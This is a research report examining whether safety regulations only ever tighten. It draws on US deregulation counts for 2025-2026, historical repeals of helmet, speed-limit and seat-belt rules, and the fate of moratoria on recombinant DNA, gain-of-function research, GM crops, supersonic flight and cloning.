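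Most of the main safety regulators contributed little. The Environmental Protection Agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Transportation and Labor together reported about $1 billion in savings, less than 0.5% of the total.

McLaughlin also reports an audit of 2,334 final rules that classified 481 as deregulatory based on what their text did. Of these, 128 only delayed a requirement. Another 55 involved a trade-off with safety or the environment, and these matter most for the ratchet claim. Only 13 of the 481 had dollar figures. Their savings total about $700 million a year, which would be roughly $10 billion as a lump sum under OIRA's conversion method. This is a lower bound for all 481, since the other rules presumably saved something too.

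The administration had a clearer effect on new rules. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,441 regulations in 2025, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute calls the lowest annual total on record. Writing fewer rules slows the rulebook's growth but removes nothing from it.

The GW center considered this slowdown more substantial than the repeals, but one of its comparisons is misleading. It contrasted the 61,584 pages in the 2025 Federal Register, the government's daily record of new rules and notices, with 97,874 in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term. McLaughlin, using the center's own data, gives 61,950 pages for 2017, almost the same as in 2025.

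Most of the economically important rules that agencies issued in 2026 were deregulatory. The American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) counted 70 deregulatory and 11 regulatory rules with a measurable economic effect published between October 2025 and early July 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counted only completed rules with annual effects of at least $100 million, and found 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory.

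Eleven of those 37 rules deal directly with physical risks. The administration itself classified eight of them as deregulatory, including rules on pipelines, fuel transport, laboratory medical tests and toxic emissions from power plants. The three it classified as regulatory cover seat belt reminders, waste incinerators and water quality in the Delaware River. These labels do not measure how much protection each rule added or removed.

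| Count | Period | Loosening | Tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIRA, all actions | First eight months of the administration | 646 | 5 |
| OIRA, loosening limited to changes in the code | Same | 218 | 5 |
| American Action Forum, rules with a measurable economic effect | October 2025 to early July 2026 | 70 | 11 |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute, significant rules | First half of 2026 | 59 | 28 |
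| Competitive Enterprise Institute, economically significant rules | Completed in the 2026 agenda | 25 | 12 |
| Those that deal with physical risks | Same | 8 | 3 |

The ratio of loosening to tightening falls from 129:1 to about 2:1 when both are counted by the same definition. Loosening outnumbers tightening in every independent tally, but by less than 10:1.

Congress also cancelled rules directly. Trump signed 22 resolutions under the Congressional Review Act in 2025, more than half of the 42 ever enacted. Agencies have issued around 100,000 rules since 1996, so Congress has cancelled about 0.04 percent of them this way. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's figure of 0.0004 percent has a misplaced decimal point. The act applies only to recent rules, so its record is weak evidence of whether governments can remove old ones.

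### When one rule outweighs the rest

The American Action Forum estimated net savings from new rules at $1.1 trillion for the first nine months of fiscal year 2026. Of that, $1.09 trillion came from the EPA's repeal of its "endangerment finding", the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and of the vehicle emission limits that depended on it. A count of rules would treat this repeal as one of 70 deregulatory actions, although the forum estimates that it saves many times more than the other 69 combined.

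The savings figures are disputed too. By October 2026 the EPA was claiming more than $1.6 trillion in savings from its deregulatory actions, according to WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026). Farber (2026), in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, calls the agency's claim a house of cards. Even an accurate figure for avoided costs would not show how much protection people had lost, because a rule's cost can be out of proportion to the number of deaths it prevents.

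### Policy drift

Counts of rules also miss policy drift. Eisner traces it at the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards. Congress wrote their main statutes in great detail in the early 1970s so that later presidents and agency heads could not easily weaken them formally, but this also meant that only Congress could update them.

Congress passed an average of 9.8 significant statutes a year between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, but only 5.6 a year between 1990 and 2012. After the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, it passed one significant environmental statute and none on workplace safety.

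Budgets did not keep up either. In 2014 dollars, the EPA's budget fell from $11.3 billion in 1995 to $8.2 billion in 2014, below its average under President Reagan. OSHA's rose by only 10 percent between 1992 and 2014, and Congress barred the agency from spending money on writing rules on repetitive strain injuries. Spending is an imperfect measure of protection, because an agency needs fewer inspectors if most firms already comply.

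OSHA's record in the 1980s is more direct evidence. Under Reagan, the agency carried out fewer inspections and became laxer in its enforcement, although the Occupational Safety and Health Act remained in force. In 1982 it also began giving lower inspection priority to employers with good safety programmes.

Controls on regulators can last as long as the rules those regulators write. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to submit new rules to the White House with an analysis of their costs and benefits. President Clinton replaced that order with a similar one in 1993, and Eisner notes that the system was still in place more than three decades after Reagan introduced it.

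### Which versions of the claim can these numbers test?

The eight deregulatory rules on physical risks are possible counterexamples to the strict version, although some may still fail in court and others may not have lowered protection. A fall in the total number of restrictions is weaker evidence, since agencies can reduce the total by deleting rules that no longer applied to anyone.

The evidence supports the claim that regulations tend to tighten better than the claim that they only tighten. Environmental policies in rich democracies nearly tripled in number over 44 years, and in social policy additions outnumbered removals by about four to one. This is good evidence that governments add policies more often than they remove them, but much weaker evidence that they tighten more than they loosen, because the counts include subsidies and leave out changes in limits and enforcement.

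The American figures since 2025 show the opposite, but they cover less than two years under a president who ordered agencies to deregulate. The change could be a short dip like the ones Romano found in banking rules.

None of these counts can test the lock-in version, because they mix very strict regimes with ordinary rules. Suppose a country has 100 rules, of which 90 each have a 5 percent chance of repeal every year and ten can never be repealed. The average chance of repeal in the first year is 4.5 percent, which would suggest that rules are regularly repealed. After 30 years, only about 19 of the 90 remain, along with all ten permanent rules. Researchers could detect those ten only by measuring the repeal rate of the strictest rules separately, but regimes as strict as a ban on a technology are so rare that they have to be studied one at a time.

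## What happened when governments repealed rules?

Individual cases can show who pushed for a repeal, what happened to the people the rule had protected, and whether the rule came back, none of which appears in counts of how often governments remove rules. Many of the best-studied cases involve rules for American roads.

### How airlines and truckers lost their protection

Congress voted to deregulate airlines in 1978 and removed much of the economic regulation of trucking in 1980. Most airlines had opposed the first change, and the truckers' trade association and the truck drivers' union had opposed the second. Neither change concerned safety, but both show that well-organised groups can fail to block deregulation.

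The economist George Stigler's influential 1971 theory of regulation made this result surprising. In Peltzman's summary (*The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, 1989), politicians serve their own interests, and interest groups influence regulation by giving them money or other support. *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks* concludes that such a theory can explain why Congress deregulated air cargo and railways, where the industries wanted it, but not why it deregulated passenger airlines or trucking.

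One possible explanation is that protection from competition had lost much of its value. Airlines could not compete on price, so they added flights and served better meals, which used up the profits that high fares were supposed to bring. The explanation fits trucking less well, because truckers' operating permits still sold for large sums.

Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk gave a more political explanation in their 1985 book *The Politics of Deregulation*. According to McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation*, they describe agencies captured by industry and politicians who used public hearings to attack those agencies for blatant protectionism. Economists supplied the analysis, and reformers such as the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, took over the agencies.

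Moore writes in *Rail and Truck Reform* that economists began calling trucking naturally competitive almost as soon as Congress regulated it in 1935. Defenders of the regulations predicted that repeal would bring chaos, cut-throat competition and eventually a monopoly.

Safety regulation continued in both trucking and aviation, and Congress ordered new truck safety rules in 1984. The fatal accident rate of American airlines kept falling after 1978, although some people feared that airlines under pressure to cut fares would also cut maintenance. The economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, which gave the fear some basis, but she found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous overall.

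### Motorcycle helmets

Motorcycle helmet laws directly test the strict version of the ratchet claim, because many states repealed them outright. In 1967 the federal government told states to require helmets for all riders or risk losing highway money. By the end of that year 22 states had these universal laws, and by 1975 47 did, according to a report by Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

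Riders' organisations challenged helmet laws in court as violations of personal liberty, but they made more progress in Congress. The Senate voted in December 1975 to end the financial penalty for states without helmet laws (*Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States*), and the change became law in 1976. The libertarian magazine Reason attributes the decision mainly to the states' resentment of federal orders. By 1978 half of the states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders.

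More repeals followed over the next few decades. In 1991 Congress created a milder penalty for states without helmet laws, then abolished it in 1995. Florida ended its universal law in 2000 and Michigan did so in 2012. Pennsylvania repealed its 35-year-old law in 2003 but still required helmets for riders under 21 and for older riders who were newly licensed or had not taken an approved safety course (Cherry, 2010, *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*). By 2008 only 20 states had universal laws, 26 had partial ones and four had none, according to Medical Xpress (2008).

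The repeals gave researchers a natural experiment. *The repeal of helmet use laws and increased motorcyclist mortality* (Watson, Zador and Wilks, 1980) compared monthly deaths in each of the 24 states that repealed or weakened their helmet laws between 1975 and 1978 with deaths in other states of the same region. This removes influences that affect a whole region, such as a warm spring that brings out more riders. Early estimates of the increase in deaths ranged from almost nothing to nearly 40 percent.

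The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the research on motorcycle helmet laws in 1991. Nearly all riders wore helmets under universal laws, compared with about half under partial laws or none. Death rates were generally 20 to 40 percent lower while a universal law was in force than before it or after its repeal, which means they were about 25 to 67 percent higher without the law.

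Later research found a smaller effect. Lilliard Richardson and David Houston compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1975 to 2004 and found that repealing helmet laws raised the death rate by an average of 12.2 percent, as Medical Xpress reported. That looks low given the GAO's findings on how well helmets protect riders. Suppose a helmet cuts a rider's risk of death by 28 percent, the lowest figure in the GAO's review. If every rider wore one under the law and half stopped after repeal, deaths should rise by about 19 percent. The average effect may be smaller because fewer than half of riders stopped wearing helmets in some states.

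Evidence from Michigan is less direct. Science-Based Medicine's *The cost of repealing mandatory motorcycle helmet laws* describes a paper by surgeons that linked the state's repeal to more deaths and brain injuries. Hospital studies like this can describe injuries in detail, but on their own they can't separate the effect of a repeal from changes in who rides and how much.

These repeals refute the strict version of the claim that safety regulations only tighten. State legislatures deliberately repealed helmet laws, riders stopped wearing helmets, more of them died, and most of the states did not restore the laws. As Jones and Bayer point out in *Paternalism and its discontents*, strong evidence that the laws saved lives did not prevent their repeal.

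But helmet laws were unusually easy to attack. A rider without a helmet mostly endangers himself, and riders led the campaign for repeal. Legislators who voted for repeal had little reason to fear blame from riders who had asked to take the risk.

### Speed limits

Speed limits are a closer comparison with most safety rules, because a fast driver endangers other people. In 1974, Congress responded to an oil embargo by imposing a national limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel, and all 50 states complied within three months. Congress made the emergency limit permanent in January 1975, after the embargo had ended.

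By then the limit was also justified as a safety measure. A National Research Council committee estimated that it had prevented 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in 1974 and was still preventing 2,000 to 4,000 a year in 1983 (Farmer, 2019, *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*). Drivers disliked it anyway. In April 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstate highways, and 38 states did so before the end of the year.

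Congress abolished the national speed limit in December 1995. Within a year, 23 states had raised their limits on rural interstates to 70 or 75 mph, and by April 2019, 41 states had limits of at least 70 mph on some roads.

*Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009) attributed 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005 to the higher US speed limits that followed the repeal, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8,739 to 16,352. The estimate comes from a model of deaths on different types of road. It excludes Hawaii, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia for statistical reasons (UIC Today, *Higher Speed Limits Cost Lives*).

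Farmer, who worked for a research institute funded by insurers, modelled how each state's death rate per mile from 1993 to 2017 varied with its highest speed limit, allowing for unemployment, seat-belt use, the share of young drivers and the general trend. He then used the model to estimate that there would have been 36,760 fewer deaths over the 25 years, including 1,934 fewer in 2017, if every state had kept its 1993 limit. His yearly figures for 1995 to 2005 add up to about 15,700, which is within Friedman and colleagues' interval.

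| Work | Roads and years | Estimated effect of higher limits |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | All roads, 1995–2005 | 3.2% more deaths overall, 9.1% more on rural interstates |
| Farmer | All roads, 1993–2017 | For each 5 mph, 8.5% more deaths on interstates and freeways and 2.8% more on other roads |

Other researchers found much larger effects on the fastest roads. Grabowski and Morrisey (2007) used data from 1982 to 2002 and found that repeal raised deaths on rural interstates by 36 to 37 percent, four times Friedman and colleagues' figure for the same type of road. Van Benthem (2011), in *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways*, compared highways where the limit rose in California, Oregon and Washington with similar highways in the same state where it did not. Raising the limit by 10 miles per hour made traffic only 3 to 4 miles per hour faster but caused 34 to 60 percent more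 fatal accidents. The evidence is therefore much stronger on the direction of the effect than on its size.

Critics have disputed whether higher speed limits increased deaths at all. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, pointed out that safety campaigners had predicted 6,400 more deaths if limits rose, but that the death rate per mile fell to a record low in 1997. The campaigners' prediction was too high, as Farmer's figures imply about 1,300 extra deaths in 1997, roughly a fifth of that number. But a falling death rate does not show that higher limits were harmless. In Farmer's model, the rate on interstates was dropping by about 3 percent a year for other reasons, so it could reach a record low and still be higher than it would have been under the old limits.

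The economists Charles Lave and Patrick Elias argued that the higher limits on rural interstates after the 1987 change drew traffic away from more dangerous roads and freed the police to patrol those roads. They estimated that overall death rates fell by 3 to 5 percent. If they were right, studies of interstates alone would count the harm but miss the benefit on other roads. However, Grabowski and Morrisey looked for a fall in driving or deaths on other rural roads and found very little sign of one.

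Mawson and Walley (2014), in *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*, accept that returning to a 55 mph speed limit would probably save lives, but they call that limit arbitrary, since a limit of 40 would save more. They would rather make cars safer and eventually automate them. They note that 77 percent of deaths in 2008 occurred at speeds of 55 mph or below. That figure is a poor measure of risk because it doesn't account for how much people drive at each speed.

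Van Benthem's results also help explain why the limit was unpopular. He calculated that raising a limit from 55 to 65 mph costs society three to ten times as much as it gains, once pollution and harm to others are included. But many individual drivers benefit, because they save time while much of the harm falls on other people. Drivers also noticed the delay that the 55 mph limit caused, but had no way to identify the people it had saved.

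The speed limit fits parts of both accounts of regulation. It began as an emergency measure, became permanent and outlasted the emergency by more than 20 years, much as Higgs would have predicted. Yet Congress then repealed it, even though researchers had already linked its partial loosening in 1987 to more deaths. The limit didn't force anyone to give up cars, so its repeal doesn't test the claim that very strict regimes become hard to reverse.

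### The seat-belt interlock

Congress turned much faster against the seat-belt interlock, a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. NHTSA effectively required it in most cars of the 1974 model year. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and owners complained to their representatives.

In October 1974, about a year after cars with seat belt interlocks went on sale, Congress forbade NHTSA to require them. It also forbade the agency to require warning buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds, a restriction that stayed in the law until 2012. The repeal therefore also stopped the agency from trying a milder version of the rule for almost four decades.

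Politicians' desire to avoid blame usually discourages them from loosening safety rules, but here it encouraged them to do so. The interlock annoyed millions of voters every morning, and the people it would have saved did not know that it would save them.

### Why Reagan's safety rollback faded

President Reagan took office in 1981 intending to cut regulation, including health and safety rules. Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley (1994), in *Health and Safety Regulation*, divide his presidency into a period of deregulation from 1981 to 1983 and a return to ordinary regulation from 1984 to 1989.

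Enforcement weakened first. OSHA proposed $25.5 million in fines in 1980 and $5.6 million in 1982. Its new head required inspectors to get his approval for any fine above $10,000, and the number of fines that large fell by 80 percent. The EPA referred 210 civil cases to the Justice Department in 1980 and 112 in 1982.

Later officials reversed these changes as easily as Reagan's first appointees had made them. OSHA's proposed fines reached $45 million in 1988, the highest in its history. In 1989 it fined one company, USX, $7.3 million, more than all the fines it had proposed in 1982. The EPA's referrals rose to 372 in 1988, and the number of major rules it proposed each year rose from between three and five to about 20.

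Under the Reagan administration, rules changed less than enforcement did. The administration suspended 172 rules from the last days of the Carter presidency, then approved 112 unchanged and withdrew only 18. It also announced a large package of regulatory relief for carmakers, but Viscusi and colleagues conclude that this mostly postponed costs and did not change the long-term structure of car regulation. A task force under Vice President Bush prompted agencies to revise 76 rules before he closed it in August 1983.

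Viscusi and colleagues mostly blame the administration's failure to change the underlying statutes. Congress had told the agencies to protect people with little regard to cost, and the Clean Air Act prohibited the EPA from considering cost when it set air quality standards. An agency head who wanted weaker rules still had to follow those laws. The administration focused on tax reform in Congress and never tried to rewrite the statutes.

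Some companies that had fought the rules also stopped wanting repeal. The textile industry had challenged limits on cotton dust, which damages workers' lungs, in the Supreme Court. By the time Reagan's officials reviewed the limits, the largest manufacturers already complied with them, and they joined the unions in asking OSHA to keep the rule. Romano describes the same effect of sunk costs in banking.

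Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first EPA head, made loosening rules look like neglect. Critics accused her agency of incompetence and of favours to industry. In March 1983, Reagan replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, who had led the EPA when it was founded in 1970, to restore its credibility. Courts also pushed agencies to regulate. Unions won orders that made OSHA consider new rules on asbestos, lead and other hazards, and a 1986 decision barred the White House from delaying rules that had legal deadlines.

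The temporary loosening caused no obvious harm. The rate of deaths from workplace accidents fell by 3.2 percent a year in the 1980s, twice as fast as in the 1970s, and air pollution continued to decline. One reason may be that OSHA had inspected so few workplaces even before 1981 that fewer inspections made little difference.

Some of the cuts lasted through the 1980s, although Viscusi and colleagues call the deregulation effort "a temporary policy aberration". OSHA's permanent staff fell from 3,015 in 1980 to 2,415 in 1989. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, shrank from 871 to 487. Unlike the EPA's staffing, the commission's never became a public issue, which may be why nobody reversed the cuts.

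### The courts and the passive-restraint case

Courts can also stop an agency from dropping a rule. The leading American case concerned passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. In 1977 the Carter administration ordered carmakers to phase them in from the 1982 model year. Reagan's NHTSA delayed the requirement and then revoked it in October 1981.

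NHTSA reasoned that the rule might not save many lives because carmakers were planning to install automatic belts that owners could unhook. In his 1982 essay *Health and Safety*, Viscusi complained that the agency had not explained itself properly. The economist William Nordhaus had calculated that the benefits of airbags would exceed their costs. NHTSA answered only that earlier studies conflicted, which left it open to the charge that it cared more about helping carmakers than about choosing the best policy.

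Insurance companies sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. It held that an agency repealing a rule, like one issuing a rule, must examine the evidence and give a reasoned explanation. The Court rejected the carmakers' argument that revoking a rule was like deciding not to make one, which courts rarely question. NHTSA had failed the test because it never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

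All the judges agreed on that point. Four of them thought the agency's reasoning about automatic belts was adequate, and wrote that a new president's different philosophy is a legitimate reason to reconsider a rule. In 2009 the Court added that an agency must show that the law permits its new policy and that there are good reasons for it, but doesn't have to prove that it is better than the old one.

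The ruling led the Department of Transportation to order carmakers in 1984 to phase in passive restraints unless enough states made wearing seat belts compulsory. Viscusi and colleagues list this regulation as saving an estimated 1,850 lives a year at about $300,000 per life, which made it one of the most cost-effective regulations of the decade. Congress later required airbags in all new cars.

Like other veto points, State Farm slows tightening as well as loosening, so it does not by itself make rules only tighten. Governments can also loosen regulation without meeting the State Farm test. Congress can repeal a rule without giving a court any reasons, as it did with the interlock, and an agency can inspect and fine less, because courts seldom review decisions not to enforce. The test does apply to agencies' repeals since January 2025, so courts may strike some of them down.

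### The Boeing 737 MAX and the return of stricter rules

Governments are most likely to reverse a loosening of rules after a disaster that people can connect to it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Congress had encouraged this delegation for years, and a law that President Trump signed 24 days before the first crash encouraged it further. The standards for aircraft stayed the same, but the government did less of the checking itself. It's hard to know whether closer supervision would have caught the fault.

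In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf, made manufacturers disclose more about systems that affect safety, and introduced penalties for supervisors who pressured those employees. It also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying a new airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults.

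Congress and the FAA have already relaxed parts of this tighter regulation. Two new versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them in December 2022 in return for other safety improvements. The FAA took over the final safety sign-off on each new MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of that work again.

The American cases suggest that loosening lasts longer when legislators write it into law. Congress never brought back the seat-belt interlock or the national speed limit, and most states that dropped universal helmet laws have not restored them, whereas Reagan's cuts in enforcement lasted only a few years. But these are a handful of well-known cases, and the changes that lasted also had support from ordinary drivers or riders, so legislation may be only part of the reason they lasted.

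The number of deaths does not explain which rules governments restored. Farmer estimates that higher speed limits killed more than five times as many Americans in 2017 as the two MAX crashes killed in total. Those deaths were spread over thousands of accidents, and nobody can tell which of the accidents would have happened under the old limits. After the MAX crashes, Congress tightened the rules again within two years, while states were still raising their speed limits.

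## Do temporary bans on a technology end?

A moratorium stops an activity altogether, so it comes closer to testing the lock-in version of the ratchet claim than a speed limit does. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett sorts moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that governments later turned into indefinite bans. Several of his cases don't clearly fit either group.

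### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They often grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to add genes to *E. coli* from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, but he postponed the experiment in 1971 after other scientists objected.

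*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes how, in July 1974, a committee that Berg led for the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists worldwide to stop two kinds of experiment voluntarily. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a host cell. The committee wanted the pause to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. It also called for an international conference early in 1975, so scientists already had a date for discussing whether to resume.

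About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. A ban can keep researchers from gathering the evidence for lifting it, and the experiments these biologists had stopped were the ones most likely to show whether the danger was real. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted a way around this called biological containment, in which researchers would use bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. One group of participants designed a safer virus overnight.

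On the last day, the participants overwhelmingly agreed that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. The pause had lasted seven months. Only four or five people voted against the conference's final statement, including James Watson, who had helped call the pause but now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions. The next day, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

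The rules that replaced the pause lasted much longer. NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. They banned the experiments NIH considered most dangerous and set four levels of physical containment for the rest, from ordinary laboratory precautions to ultrasecure laboratories, according to Time's *Doomsday*. At first they applied only to researchers funded by NIH, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily.

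Public alarm grew after the pause ended. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, recounts that members of Congress proposed measures from laboratory licences to a complete moratorium. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Several states and towns passed their own rules.

At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists concluded that there was no serious danger of K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most of them used, turning into a harmful gut infection. Yet NIH did not substantially relax the rules until December 1978, partly because the 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for revising them. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, calls the process a "long struggle" in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

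The 1978 guidelines included a revision procedure. NIH had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director then made the decision. NIH also appointed 14 new members to the committee, including six who were not biologists. After that it loosened the rules quickly:

| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lowered containment for many K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify only a local committee |
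| November 1980 | Lowered containment for more kinds of host cell |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simplified the guidelines but kept them compulsory |

About 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so within five years NIH had exempted most of the field. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped call the 1974 pause, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. But a working group disagreed, and in February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

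The relaxation of these compulsory guidelines is better evidence against the strict version of the ratchet claim than the end of the voluntary pause is. It also shows how regulators can loosen safety rules in response to evidence. Containment let researchers gain experience with the technique, and a standing committee could act on what they learned without asking Congress. If Congress had passed one of the 1977 bills, some of those changes might have required new legislation. The pause and the guidelines together probably delayed research by two or three years at most, well short of Barnett's ten-year threshold.

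The guidelines are still in force. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a broader policy. It would cover all research on biohazards, including unmodified disease-causing microbes, and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or help it spread. In 2012 two groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to pass between ferrets through the air, which led to a year-long moratorium on such work, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

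A second pause began in October 2014, after safety lapses at American laboratories. The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent work. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, following advice from an expert board and a scientific conference. Officials expected this to take less than a year, but it took more than three, until December 2017. The new policy allowed funding for the riskiest projects if they passed a special review.

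To end this pause, the government only had to finish a review and adopt a policy, which it eventually did. Nobody was required to show that the research was safe.

The restrictions then returned in a stronger form. After the Covid-19 pandemic started a bitter dispute over whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a University of Maine notice, NIH ended support for such projects in countries it considered hostile or poorly supervised, and suspended the others at least until the government had a new policy.

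That policy came in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or one that resists vaccines, if the result could seriously harm society. The ban covers any biological agent, not just the three groups of viruses covered by the 2014 pause. Agencies may still fund a borderline project if an independent board finds that it falls outside the ban.

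The suspension lasts until the agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the board. The policy gives them up to 180 days, until January 2027. In September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the affected projects as paused.

Microbiologists object that the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the ban's vague wording will cause confusion.

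Barnett counts the 2014 pause among those that ended quickly, but a stricter ban followed less than eight years after it ended. Aircraft certification was similarly tightened after the 737 MAX crashes, though nobody has established that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic. The new ban is also easier to undo than its wording suggests, because it rests on an executive order and the White House science office must review it at least every four years. It also does not stop privately funded research.

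### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops, though it passed no law against them. In 1999 several national governments said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a GM maize for import in May 2004, ending a halt of about six years.

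The governments had therefore made more regulation a condition of lifting the halt, and GM farming hardly recovered afterward. A 2015 law let national governments ban the growing of crops that the EU had approved, and more than half did. The only GM crop European farmers still grow is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998.

The EU has adopted looser rules for some newer methods of altering plants. According to the European Commission, a regulation adopted in June 2026 covers plants that breeders produce by making targeted changes to existing genes or by adding genes from plants that could interbreed with them. The old law still covers these plants until the new rules apply on 17 July 2028. From that date, the Commission says, authorities will check whether a plant qualifies for the lighter rules and, if it does, treat it like a conventional one. Plants with more complex changes will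 still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GM label.

Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that large seed companies had long wanted the change, while the consumer group SAFE objected that shoppers would have no way to identify the exempted plants.

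But the EU exempted only a new technique, not the GM crops that started the dispute. A plant carrying a gene from an unrelated species will face the same law in 2028 as before, after some 30 years of field experience elsewhere.

### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound in the United States without special permission. The agency said it wanted to protect people from the loud boom that a supersonic aircraft's shock waves make on the ground, not to forbid speed itself. The ban had no end date, but the agency said quieter flights might become possible later, and it issued special permits partly so that future aircraft could demonstrate them.

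The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace the ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise limit. Airlines could fly at any speed if the boom raised air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom reached roughly 2 pounds per square foot, so the proposal would still prohibit booms that loud over American cities. Operators could comply by using newer aircraft, or flight techniques that keep the boom from reaching the ground.

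In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to change its ban on supersonic flight over land, and the FAA published its proposal in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The order sets a deadline of June 2027 for the final rule. Until then, the ban remains in force, 53 years after the FAA introduced it.

The ban probably lasted so long partly because few people were trying to end it. Concorde lost money for other reasons, including its fuel consumption, and retired in 2003. The FAA cites growing interest in supersonic aircraft and better technology as reasons for acting now. However, the case only partly tests the ratchet claim, because a sonic boom is mostly a nuisance, while safety regulations limit more serious harm.

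### Bans that have lasted

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests broke down, although Barnett describes it as one that a treaty later made permanent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three countries signed a separate treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

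France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. No country has done so since. The treaty has no end date, though members can withdraw with three months' notice. It probably lasted because it banned the tests that spread radioactive fallout but let armies continue testing underground.

Bans on human reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of another person, followed the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. President Clinton barred federal funding for it and asked private laboratories to hold off. His bioethics commission recommended a law that would expire after three to five years so that Congress would have to reconsider it, but Congress never passed one. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and dozens of other countries have also banned it, mostly without an end date. Australia reviewed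 its ban and in 2006 allowed researchers to make cloned embryos, but it still forbids creating a cloned child.

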